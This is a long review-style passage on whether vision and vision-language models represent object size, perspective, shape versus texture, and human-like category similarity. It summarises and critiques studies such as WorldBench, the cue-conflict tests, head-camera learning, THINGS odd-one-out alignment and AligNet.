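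Min and colleagues claim in their abstract that the bias grows with more training data, but their results are mixed. On EmbSpatial-Bench, training on two million spatial examples widened the gap for Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 22 to 37 points, while the gaps for Molmo and NVILA narrowed slightly. The kind of training may matter more than the amount. RoboRefer, which shares NVILA's base model but was also trained on pictures with measured depth, scored much higher on both arrangements, although a gap of 27 points remained on EmbSpatial-Bench.

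### Recognising an object and judging its size

A model can recognise cars at any image size without being able to judge how large any particular car is. A toy car 10 cm high and 1 m away appears the same height in an image as a real car 1.5 m high and 15 m away, and an image classifier can correctly label both "car". Judging real size requires both the image size and an estimate of distance, so a model that ignores image size may recognise objects well but can't judge how large they are. Good recognition of near and distant objects is therefore not evidence of size constancy.

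Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested size constancy more directly in *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*. They also tested colour constancy (judging an object's colour as unchanged in different light) and shape constancy (for example, judging a plate to be round when seen at an angle). They gave 155 VLMs pictures and videos, mostly photographs, with some material from classic psychology experiments. The number of experiments is 236 in the abstract but 253 in the introduction and the list of materials.

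Average accuracy was 72.3% for shape, 58.8% for colour and 58.4% for size. The best models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored above 90% overall, and the weakest below 20%. Larger models tended to do better, especially on size, where a model with ten times as many parameters scored about 13 percentage points higher on average. Parameter count explained about 31% of the variation between models.

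Sun and colleagues suggest that shape constancy is easier for models because they can use simple geometric shortcuts, while size constancy requires some representation of three-dimensional space. The shape questions may also have been easier. Sun and colleagues also propose that size constancy improves abruptly above roughly 10 to 13 billion parameters, but the statistical model they report fits a steady increase with the logarithm of parameter count, so it doesn't test for a jump.

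A model can also answer correctly from general knowledge. Someone who knows that cars are usually about the same size can say that a distant car is as large as a nearby one without examining the picture. Sun and colleagues ask whether VLMs compensate for distance or have only learned which answers usually go with such pictures. Matched pictures in which the distant object really is smaller would help to distinguish the two, much as Luo and colleagues' controls did for conservation.

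### Objects that approach the camera

Video generators have to draw an object at the right size in every frame. In WorldBench, Upadhyay and colleagues tested this with objects that move towards or away from the camera. Scores again range from 0 to 1 and measure how much the generated and true outlines overlap. The first four columns cover simulated scenes with spheres or less regular objects, and the last covers real footage.

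| | Object approaching | Object receding | Sphere approaching | Sphere receding | Real footage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-1 autoregressive | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Cosmos-2, 2 billion parameters | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Cosmos-2, 14 billion parameters | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Cosmos-2.5, 2 billion parameters | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.09 |

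On real videos, every model scored lowest on scale and perspective out of WorldBench's four concepts, including a fifth model, the diffusion version of Cosmos-1, which scored 0.04. Scores for scale were much lower on real videos than on simulated ones, although Upadhyay and colleagues say that models perform similarly on both. Each concept had only 10 to 14 real videos, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

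A low overlap score could come from an error in speed rather than perspective. Suppose a generated object grows exactly as perspective requires but approaches slightly too slowly, so it appears 2.5 m from the camera when it should be 2 m away. Its outline is then 0.8 times as wide and as high as it should be, so the overlap is only 0.64 even if the object is perfectly centred. The same half-metre error at 20 m would give an overlap of 0.95.

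When an object moves along flat ground in a video with a level camera, the ratio of its height in the image to the distance in the image from its base to the horizon should stay constant. If the ratio changes, the model has drawn an object that grows or shrinks as it moves. This check doesn't depend on the object's speed.

WorldBench also includes written questions for VLMs, 38 of them about scale and perspective. These questions were true-or-false or had up to four choices. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 61% correctly, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 55%, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered 50%. With so few questions, the gap between 61% and 50% is only four answers. All of these models date from 2025.

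### What text teaches about size

Knowing the usual sizes of things would help a model judge distance, and some of this knowledge can come from text alone. In *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features from word embeddings*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022) looked for this knowledge in GloVe, which represents each word as a fixed list of numbers. They defined a direction from words such as "small" to words such as "large" and measured how far along it other words lie, an operation called projection.

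Real word lists contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose "small" is (1, 1) and "large" is (4, 5). The direction from one to the other is (3, 4), which has a length of 5. A word's position on the scale is the sum of its numbers multiplied by those of the direction, divided by that length:

- "mouse" at (2, 1) gives (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 2.0
- "dog" at (2, 3) gives (2 × 3 + 3 × 4) / 5 = 3.6
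- "horse" at (3, 4) gives (3 × 3 + 4 × 4) / 5 = 5.0

The projection puts the three animals in the correct order of size. Grand and colleagues compared such scales with people's ratings of size, danger and other properties, and found that the scales and ratings often agreed, though not for every property and category. Word associations contain information about relative size, even though nobody trained GloVe to estimate it.

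Knowing which objects are larger than others is not enough to calculate a distance, which requires a height in metres. In *Do Language Embeddings Capture Scales?*, Zhang, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) trained probes to predict quantities such as an object's mass and length from the frozen representations of language models. The representations contained much of this information, but not enough for everyday reasoning about quantities. Writing the numbers in the training text in scientific notation improved the results, which suggests that the difficulty was partly due to how the models processed numbers.

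Learning from text doesn't by itself make a model good at judging scale in pictures. DepthVLM, one of the models in Jiang and colleagues' comparison, is built on Qwen3-VL, a VLM trained on large amounts of text. When given the focal length, DepthVLM typically got the scale wrong by about 19%, compared with about 9% for MoGe-3, which has no language model. DepthVLM also distorted the shape of the scene much more often. The two models differ in design and training data, so the comparison doesn't show whether knowledge from text helped DepthVLM. To find out, researchers would need to train the same depth model with and without the language training.

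## Shape, texture and continuity in learning object categories

A child who hears an unfamiliar wooden object called "a dax" has to work out which other things are daxes. The word could apply to anything of the same colour, material or shape. In *The importance of shape in early lexical learning* (1988), Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones reported that young children usually choose objects of the same shape, a tendency called the *shape bias*. By the age of three, children apply a new noun for an object to others of the same shape, but a new adjective to things of the same colour or texture, according to a summary of this research in *Perception, ontology, and word meaning* (Soja, Carey and Spelke, 1992).

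Shape is a good clue to what a solid object is. A cup can be blue or white, steel or china, but it has to be hollow and open at the top to hold a drink, and it keeps its shape when someone moves it. Sand and water take the shape of whatever holds them, so their shape reveals little about what they are. A learner who already expects objects to be solid and to persist therefore has a reason to rely on shape. A bias toward shape could also come from learning words. Many of children's first nouns each refer to things of similar shape, and Landau and colleagues proposed that learning such nouns trains children to attend to shape.

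Image classifiers learn category names from separate photographs, without handling objects or seeing them disappear and return. They can therefore help show whether names and pictures are enough to make a learner rely on shape.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested people and networks on pictures that combined the shape of one category with the texture of another. They made these with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. One picture showed a cat with an elephant's skin. The network ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%, and no kind of cat was among its three most likely answers.

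ResNet-50 is a *convolutional network*, which applies the same small filters all over a picture. Like the other three networks in the study, it had learned from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then clicked on one of 16 categories. Their instructions didn't mention shape or texture. For each observer, the researchers calculated

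shape share = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

If an observer gives the shape's category for 20 pictures out of 100, the texture's category for 60 and another category for 20, the shape share is 20/80, or 25%. Across 1,280 pictures, the shape share was 95.9% for people and, among the networks, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. These figures leave out a substantial number of pictures that both people and networks found hard to recognise.

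Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape share of 81%. The original network had the same architecture, so the architecture can't have caused its reliance on texture.

A network trained on ordinary photographs has little need to learn the shapes of whole objects. The researchers also tested a network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain the outline of a cat. The right category was among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs. When they trained and tested the same design on repainted pictures, the figure fell to 10%.

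This experiment also shows that a learner can come to favour shape without any experience of solid, lasting objects. The pictures were still separate, flat images, and repainting them only stopped texture from being useful. Children's shape bias therefore does not by itself show that they rely on knowledge of objects when they learn names.

### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the test with conflict pictures pushed networks towards texture and people towards shape. The borrowed textures often contained pieces of shape, such as the contours of chairs, and covered the background as well as the object. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons of the categories, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

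To avoid these problems, Burgert and colleagues used 800 ordinary photographs and weakened one cue at a time. They cut pictures into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the squares to disrupt the overall shape. A 6 by 6 grid also disrupted the shape of parts. A smoothing filter reduced texture while keeping most edges, and converting the pictures to greyscale removed colour. Twenty people chose from an alphabetical list of category names. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of the same observer's accuracy on the original photographs.

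| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Less texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

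The 6 by 6 shuffle hurt every observer's performance the most. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape (the shape of parts) and have no inherent bias towards texture. Modern training made ResNet-50 much less dependent on local shape. ViT, a transformer, scored about the same as this version of ResNet-50 on the shuffled pictures, so the newer architecture had no obvious advantage there.

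The comparison between shape and texture is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the changes were not equally strong. By the researchers' measurements, the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the original edge structure, whereas smoothing with almost the same settings as in the experiment left about 52% of the fine surface detail. A network that relied equally on both cues could therefore lose more accuracy from shuffling than from smoothing. Shuffling also adds artificial edges between the squares, and some training methods may prepare a network for such pictures, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge.

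Comparing observers on the same change is safer. Smoothing reduced people's accuracy by about 2% and the basic ResNet-50's by about 20%. That network evidently depended on texture more than people did, which fits Geirhos and colleagues' results.

Removing a cue and putting two cues in conflict can also give different results because the two tests measure different things. Suppose a network adds up evidence for each category. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the shape contributes 4 points to "cat", the fur contributes 5, and no other category gets more than 2. Removing either cue doesn't change the answer, because "cat" still has at least 4 points. But when the cat has an elephant's skin, "elephant" gets 5 points and "cat" gets 4. The network would choose the texture's category every time, so its shape share would be zero, even though it can recognise cats by shape alone.

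### Whether language makes models favour shape

Burgert and colleagues found that CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, came closest to people in their test. They suggest that learning from language makes a network's use of cues more human-like. But CLIP also learned from hundreds of millions of pictures, far more than ImageNet contains, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language.

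Other results on language are mixed. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that guiding image networks with language during training made them rely more on shape when classifying pictures whose shape and texture conflict. These pictures were based on TinyImageNet, a smaller collection. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) found that the standard conflict test did not show a clear preference for shape across a family of CLIP models. The paper treats this as a failure of the test, since earlier work had found that such models favour shape. That may be right, but the preference could also be weaker than the earlier work suggested.

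A VLM's preference for shape or texture also depends on the prompt. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that prompts could push models' answers towards either one without much effect on accuracy. Neutral prompts often gave results similar to those from prompts that favoured shape. The models therefore seem to use shape by default but still have information about texture, so how often they choose shape under one prompt does not fully describe them.

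### Successive views as a teaching signal

A network trained on separate photographs has to learn from labels or captions that two different-looking pictures show the same kind of thing. Video provides a clue without any labels, because whatever is in view now was probably in view a second ago. A training program can take two frames recorded close together and reward the network for representing them similarly. A common way to do this is to minimise

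loss = −log [ exp(sim(q, k⁺) / τ) / Σᵢ exp(sim(q, kᵢ) / τ) ]

where q is the representation of one frame, k⁺ is that of a frame close to it in time, and the kᵢ are the representations of all the frames in the comparison, including k⁺. The function sim measures similarity and reaches 1 when two representations point in the same direction. The number τ controls how much small differences in similarity matter.

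Suppose τ is 0.1 and the network compares a mug seen from the side with the same mug seen from above and with a shoe. If the similarity is 0.8 for the mug seen from above and 0.6 for the shoe, the fraction is e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁶) = 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the shoe also has a similarity of 0.8, the fraction is 0.5 and the loss rises to 0.69. Between one frame and the next, the mug's handle may turn out of sight, its image may grow, or a hand may cover part of it. The network can reduce the loss by representing features that stay the same through these changes and distinguish the mug from other things.

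However, the formula contains nothing about objects. The kitchen counter behind the mug also stays in view, so a network could do well by recognising the kitchen instead of the mug. Schaumlöffel, Aubret and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning*, reduced this problem by cropping each frame around the point where the wearer of a head-mounted camera was looking. They used about 3,600 hours of video from 931 people. For most of the video, another network had to estimate where the wearer was looking.

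To measure the effect of continuity, they trained some networks on two altered copies of the same frame, for example with different colours, and others on pairs of frames up to a few seconds apart. They used the same crop size for both. They then froze the networks and trained linear probes on several datasets of labelled pictures. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Task | ResNet-50, same frame | ResNet-50, up to 3 s apart | ViT, same frame | ViT, up to 3 s apart |
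|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual objects | 57.9 | 67.0 | 64.6 | 69.0 |
| Fine categories, such as car models | 34.9 | 38.4 | 50.1 | 50.4 |
| Ordinary categories, such as bananas | 46.0 | 46.9 | 48.5 | 46.8 |
| Scenes | 40.3 | 43.0 | 36.5 | 41.9 |

Continuity helped most with recognising an individual object from a new angle or against a new background. On one dataset, the probe learned from a single picture of each of 100 objects and had to recognise them in other positions. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 80.1%. Accuracy on ordinary categories barely improved, and ViT's fell slightly. This makes sense, because nearby frames can link the front of a mug to its back but don't usually link one mug to another. These averages have no error bars, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

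Continuity also encourages a network to group objects by where they occur. When someone looks from a pizza to a refrigerator, the training program pairs the two views. Schaumlöffel and colleagues compared the networks' object representations with a map of which objects tend to appear in the same photographs, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. ViT scored 0.41 without continuity and about 0.48 with it, while ResNet-50 hardly changed. People also associate objects from the same setting, but without treating them as the same kind of object.

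A further experiment used only pairs of frames from a period in which the wearer's gaze was nearly still. Excluding the fastest eye movements improved all three kinds of object recognition. This suggests that the signal works better when both frames show the same object. But such frames also tend to look more alike in general, so the result doesn't prove that object identity caused the improvement.

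### Categories from a child's point of view

The adults in that study had years of experience in choosing where to look, so a network may learn different things from their recordings than from a baby's. SAYCam, a set of recordings from head cameras worn by three young children, is closer to what a baby sees. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (Orhan, Gupta and Lake, 2020) showed that networks could learn useful visual categories from these recordings without labels. Schaumlöffel and colleagues describe the benefit of continuity in that study as slight.

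In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2023) trained newer networks separately on each child's recordings. Across nine tests of recognising and outlining things, the best kind of network scored about 65 to 70% as high as the same network trained on all of ImageNet, compared with 19% for an untrained network. The network trained on one child's recordings reached 69.7%, the same as a network trained on a tenth of ImageNet.

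Across ImageNet's 1,000 categories, a network trained on one child's video also tended to represent dogs, birds, reptiles, insects, vehicles, musical instruments, food and clothing in separate clusters, which were weaker or absent in an untrained network. A toddler's recordings probably contain few reptiles, so the clusters are likely to reflect general visual similarities more than knowledge of each kind of animal. The evidence for the clusters is mainly a two-dimensional plot. A stricter test would compare the network's groupings with people's, for instance through the odd-one-out judgments covered in the next section.

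Continuity can't explain these clusters. The training method compared altered copies of a single frame, so the network never learned that successive views belong together. Its representations were more sensitive to backgrounds than those learned from ImageNet. Orhan and Lake conclude that a learner may not need built-in assumptions about objects to learn broad categories, but they leave open whether it needs them to understand objects as well as humans do.

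*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) added the words that one child heard. The network learned from 61 hours of video and 37,500 transcribed utterances, recorded when the child was 6 to 25 months old. Its training used the same principle as the formula above, but paired each utterance with video frames from the same moment. In the test, the network had to choose which of four pictures matched a given word.

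On 22 categories from the child's own recordings, the network was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When the researchers shuffled the utterances before training, so that words no longer matched what the child was seeing, accuracy fell to 26.7%. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned pictures, scored 66.7%. The network did well on things that looked much the same each time, such as cars and cribs, and had more trouble with "hand" and "toy", whose examples varied more.

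These test pictures came from the same child's surroundings, so the network may have recognised a particular crib instead of cribs in general. Vong and colleagues therefore also tested 64 categories using pictures of new objects on a white background. The network's overall accuracy was only 34.7%, though it exceeded 50% for 16 of the categories. CLIP scored 99.4%, but it had trained on such pictures. One child's recordings evidently contain enough information to learn some words, but this network often failed to apply them to new examples.

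Recent research looks more closely at how often infants see the same things. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets found in infants* (2025) uses head-camera recordings to study eight kinds of object that infants often saw during mealtimes at home, and proposes that repeated experience of individual objects helps them generalise. *Towards Stable Self-Supervised Object Representations in Unconstrained Egocentric Video* (2026) addresses the related problem of keeping a network's representation of an object stable in head-camera video.

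None of the experiments above isolates an assumption about objects as the cause of the categories a network forms. Schaumlöffel and colleagues came closest, but they varied the time between frames, not whether the frames showed the same object. A more direct experiment would train two networks on pairs of frames from the same rooms, equally far apart in time and equally different in appearance. Both frames in a pair would show the same object for one network and different objects for the other. If only the first network learned categories like people's, the likely reason would be that its pairs showed the same object. Some pairs could also show an object before and after it passed behind something, to test whether linking those two views changes the categories.

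## How closely learned categories match human similarity judgments

Psychologists measure people's groupings with the *odd-one-out task*, in which a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. Researchers can give networks the same task and count how often a network's choice matches a person's.

### How a network picks the odd one out

Most people asked to pick the odd one out from a fox, a cat and a starfish choose the starfish. Lampinen and Greff (2025) report in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* that most vision models choose the cat, which they attribute to superficial features such as texture and background colour.

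These networks have no output for the task, so researchers calculate a choice from their representations. They run the three pictures through the network and compute the similarity of each pair, for instance by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. The picture outside the most similar pair is the odd one out. A function called *softmax* turns the similarities into probabilities:

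P(i and j belong together) = exp(S_ij) / [exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)]

where S_ij is the similarity of pictures i and j. Suppose the similarity is 2 for the fox and cat, 1 for the cat and starfish, and 0 for the fox and starfish. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The network therefore picks the starfish with a probability of 0.67, the fox with 0.24 and the cat with 0.09.

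Most of this research uses THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. It now includes 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people recruited online, who picked the odd one out of three pictures without being told what to base their choices on. The third picture provides a context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), which describes the design, gives the example of a tomato and milk. They belong together as food when the third object is a table, but perhaps not when it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks.

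People often disagree, which limits how well any network can score. If 15 out of 25 people choose the same picture, a network that also chooses it will match only 60% of them. For THINGS, 25 people judged each of 1,000 triplets. Judging by their answers, a perfect predictor would be right about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

### Better classifiers don't always agree more with people

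Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, gave the test to a wide range of the networks then available. How well a network classified ImageNet photographs was almost unrelated to how often it agreed with people (a correlation of 0.10). Size and architecture made no difference to this agreement, but the training task and the training pictures did. After the adjustment described below, networks that had learned from captions or from very large collections of pictures came closest to people.

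A classifier's training rewards it only for telling categories apart. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) point out in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* that this training does not directly encourage a network to place tabby cats closer to other cats than to raccoons.

In the 2022 study, the researchers also adjusted each network's representations with a *linear transformation*, which multiplies every representation by the same matrix. They fitted the matrix to make people's choices as probable as possible, then tested it on objects they had not used for fitting. Agreement rose substantially, and it also rose on two other datasets, in which people had arranged pictures on a screen by similarity. The best networks reached 60 to 61.5% on THINGS, whether they had learned from 400 million pictures or 6.6 billion. The researchers concluded that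 more data alone was unlikely to close the remaining gap.

Much like a linear probe, the transformation shows that a network contains the information needed to group objects roughly as people do, though the network's own similarities may depend more on other things. Some of the information was harder to recover. For example, the networks represented food and animals well, but many did poorly on sports equipment and objects associated with royalty.

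### Which properties people and networks use

A network may agree with people's similarity judgments for different reasons. In *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) compared the properties behind people's choices with those behind the choices of the image classifier VGG-16. They simulated 20 million choices by the network. For both the network and people, they then described each object with a short list of numbers that could predict the choices. Each number measures one *dimension*, such as how food-related or how round the object is. People's choices required 68 dimensions and the network's required 70.

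Two experts labelled the dimensions without knowing which came from people and which from the network. Most human dimensions concerned what an object is or what it is for, while the network relied more on appearance or on a mixture of appearance and meaning. Even dimensions that looked alike differed in detail. For example, the network's closest match to the human "animal" dimension gave low values to some animals and high values to cages and mesh.

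To see which dimensions mattered for a particular choice, the researchers removed them one at a time and measured how much the probabilities changed. In a sizable share of triplets, VGG-16 and people chose the same picture on the basis of different dimensions, and all of these would count as successes in an agreement score.

Du, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, reached a more favourable conclusion about language models, including some that also process pictures. They collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from these models and derived 66 dimensions from the choices. According to a summary by the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025), these dimensions correlated strongly with activity in brain regions that respond to particular categories. Models that process both pictures and text agreed with people's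 choices more than the other models did.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because their models learned from different kinds of data. VGG-16 learned from labelled photographs, in which fur or mesh is often enough to identify the category. Language models learn from text, much of which describes what things are and what people do with them. Mahner and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since CLIP, which learned from captions, depended less on appearance than the other networks they examined.

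The studies also apply different standards. Du and colleagues emphasise that the models' dimensions are understandable and related to human ones, but don't claim that they are identical. VGG-16 would partly meet that standard too, since many of its dimensions were easy to name and its pattern of similarities between objects had a correlation of 0.55 with people's. Mahner and colleagues found the mismatches only when they compared individual dimensions and looked for pictures on which those dimensions differed.

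### Training on human judgments

If networks already contain much of the information that people use, a small adjustment might bring it out. But a transformation chosen only to match people can damage the rest of the representation. The 2023 study therefore added a second goal, which was to keep pictures that were close together before the change close together afterwards:

loss = (1 − α) × disagreement with people + α × change in local similarities + penalty

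The number α sets the balance between the two goals, and the penalty discourages large changes to the representation. Muttenthaler and colleagues called the result the *gLocal* transformation, for "global" and "local". The table shows its effect on the original version of CLIP ViT-L.

| | Original | Matched to people only | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people on THINGS (%) | 46.7 | 60.1 | 60.1 |
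| Learning categories from five examples each (% correct) | 67.7 | 47.6 | 69.9 |
| Anomaly detection (score out of 100) | 90.2 | 92.8 | 95.2 |

The gLocal version agreed with people as often as the version with the simpler transformation, but without the large loss of ability to learn from few examples. With gLocal, 76% of pictures kept the same nearest neighbour, compared with 12% with the simpler transformation.

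In *anomaly detection*, a program receives pictures of one normal category and must flag anything else. Here, the program measured the distance between each new picture's representation and those of the five most similar normal pictures. A score of 90 means that a random anomaly had a larger distance than a random normal picture 90% of the time.

Some of the largest gains came on tests where the normal pictures showed different subcategories from those the program had been given before. On one such test, built from CIFAR-100, the score rose from 73.7 to 87.1. The program has to classify the new subcategories as normal, which is easier if its representation groups things broadly. A version of CLIP trained on 400 million other pictures started at 91.1 and gained only 1.6 points. Networks trained on ImageNet did not improve at anomaly detection. The researchers suggest that these networks may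 lack the concepts that people use, in which case no reweighting could recover them.

As a control, they fitted the transformation to choices that people had not made. This either left performance unchanged or made it substantially worse, so the benefit seems to come from the human judgments rather than the fitting procedure.

A linear transformation can only recombine what a network already represents. Changing the network itself requires more pictures than THINGS contains. Lampinen and Greff explain that large networks trained directly on it soon fit those few pictures too closely and lose earlier skills. The method in Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, avoids this in three steps:

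1. **Fit a teacher to people.** The researchers froze SigLIP, a large network trained on captioned pictures, and fitted a linear transformation to the THINGS judgments. The teacher learned to reproduce how divided people were as well as which picture they chose. It agreed with people on 61.7% of test triplets.
2. **Simulate judgments.** They ran the teacher on ImageNet photographs and sorted these into clusters. They then drew two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities for the three possible choices. This produced millions of simulated judgments, a dataset they called AligNet.
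3. **Train a student.** They trained other networks to give the same probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

The student's loss is the sum of p × log(p/q) over the three choices, where p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's. If the teacher gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and the student gives one third to each, the loss is about 0.27. It falls to zero when the probabilities match.

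To test the student networks, the researchers collected new judgments from 473 people on three kinds of triplets. Broad triplets contained very different things, fine triplets contained things from one category, and boundary triplets tested whether a network could detect where a category ends. The table gives the range of agreement across networks, in per cent.

| | Before | After | One person with the majority |
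|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 36.1–57.4 | 65.7–68.6 | 61.9 |
| Fine | 46.0–62.9 | 58.9–62.9 | 65.9 |
| Boundary | 70.4–93.7 | up to 93.2 | 89.2 |

The largest gains were in broad comparisons, where one image classifier had scored little better than guessing. That classifier, for example, placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar textures or backgrounds. After training, it placed lizards closer to other animals.

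The students score higher on broad triplets than the human figure, which measures how often one person agreed with the majority of the others. Individual judgments vary, so a network that predicts the typical answer can match the majority more often than a typical person does. The higher scores therefore don't mean that the students are more human-like than people.

The students also tended to be less certain on triplets that took people longer to judge. For broad comparisons, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. Two VLMs, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with people less often than the students did, but about as often as the better networks did before training, or slightly more often.

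The training also helped with other tasks. Accuracy at learning categories from a single example improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset, and DINOv2's accuracy on a set of pet photographs rose to 2.7 times its earlier level. All the networks did better on BREEDS, which tests whether a classifier that has learned a broad category from some of its subcategories can recognise others. They also improved by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify.

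These gains are harder to attribute to human judgment than those of the 2023 study. The students learned from SigLIP, a strong network that they might have improved by imitating even without the human data. BREEDS also uses ImageNet categories, so a student could already have learned from AligNet which subcategories the teacher groups together, and the shift in the test was not entirely new to it. The 2023 study's gLocal transformation involved no second network, and its control, which used choices people had not made, gives more direct evidence that the human data produced the gains.

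### Similarity depends on context

People's sense of what belongs together also depends on what else they see. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their student models don't account for this, since each picture has one fixed representation. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues added a fourth picture as context and let it change how similar the other three are to each other (*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, April 2026).

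In one of their examples, the three pictures show a dog, a canoe and a horse pulling a cart. The horse and cart could go with the dog, because both pictures contain animals, or with the canoe, because both contain vehicles. When the context is a deer, people leave out the canoe. The model computes

similarity of i and j in context c = x_iᵀ A_c x_j

where x_i and x_j are the pictures' representations and a small network calculates the matrix A_c from the context picture. To see how this works, imagine representations with only two numbers, one for "animal" and one for "vehicle". The dog is (1, 0), the canoe (0, 1) and the horse and cart (1, 1). Without context, the horse and cart has a similarity of 1 to each of the others. If the deer makes the model multiply the animal part by 2 and the vehicle part by 0.5, the similarity becomes 2 with the dog and 0.5 with the canoe, so the canoe is the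 odd one out.

Born and colleagues compared each network unchanged, with one fixed transformation for all contexts, and with the context-dependent similarity added. "Aligned" networks had already learned from AligNet. The table gives the percentage of human choices each version predicted correctly.

| | Unchanged | Fixed | Context-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6 | 59.0 | 65.7 |
| DINOv2, aligned | 57.7 | 59.8 | 68.7 |
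| SigLIP | 47.1 | 58.2 | 68.2 |
| SigLIP, aligned | 57.1 | 59.5 | 68.5 |
| ViT | 38.6 | 46.0 | 53.9 |
| ViT, aligned | 57.9 | 58.5 | 67.2 |

Context improved every network by 7 to 10 percentage points over the fixed transformation. The paper's appendix gives slightly different gains for some networks, but all the gains are clearly above zero.

The test's design may explain much of the improvement. Born and colleagues derived its answers from an experiment in which people saw a central picture, the context, surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it. They combined those two with a picture the person had not chosen, and counted the unchosen picture as the odd one out. The correct answer is therefore a picture that someone judged less like the context than the other two. A model could find it by comparing each picture with the deer, without changing how the dog, the canoe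 and the cart compare with one another. The fixed versions never received the deer, so they could not make this comparison. A baseline that picks the image least like the context would show how much the changing similarities add. Without that baseline, the result is good evidence that context helps to predict people's choices, but weaker evidence that the model adapts its similarities as people do.

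### Whether agreement implies shared assumptions

Agreement with people about categories does not show that a network shares their assumptions about objects. A student network in the AligNet method can succeed completely by reproducing three probabilities for each set of still photographs. No object in its training goes out of sight and comes back, and no judgment depends on how far away something is. The student can therefore copy human groupings without representing permanence, depth or real size.

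Models that learn from text are further evidence that agreement doesn't require such knowledge. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), representations from language models predicted many of the THINGS choices, although people had made those choices by looking at photographs. The models stayed below the human ceiling and differed from people mainly on visual dimensions. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* found that models based on language models explained people's similarity judgments best. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) reported a corresponding limit in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. Much of what people know about categories is available in text, but knowledge that comes from seeing and handling things is harder to learn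 from it.

A model may also match people on shape but not on categories. VGGT matched people on Bonnen and colleagues' test of solid shape without any training on human judgments, but none of these studies tested it on the THINGS triplets, so its categories may be very unlike people's. DINOv2 did far worse on the shape test, yet a smaller version of it agreed with people on broad categories more often than the other networks did before alignment.

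*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) measures separately whether networks and people rely on the same parts of a picture, agree about broad categories, and agree about fine visual similarity. Across six models, agreement on broad categories was strongly related to how easily people could interpret a network's features, while reliance on the same parts of a picture was not. Six models are too few to establish a general pattern, but a high score on one measure evidently can't be used as a substitute for the others.

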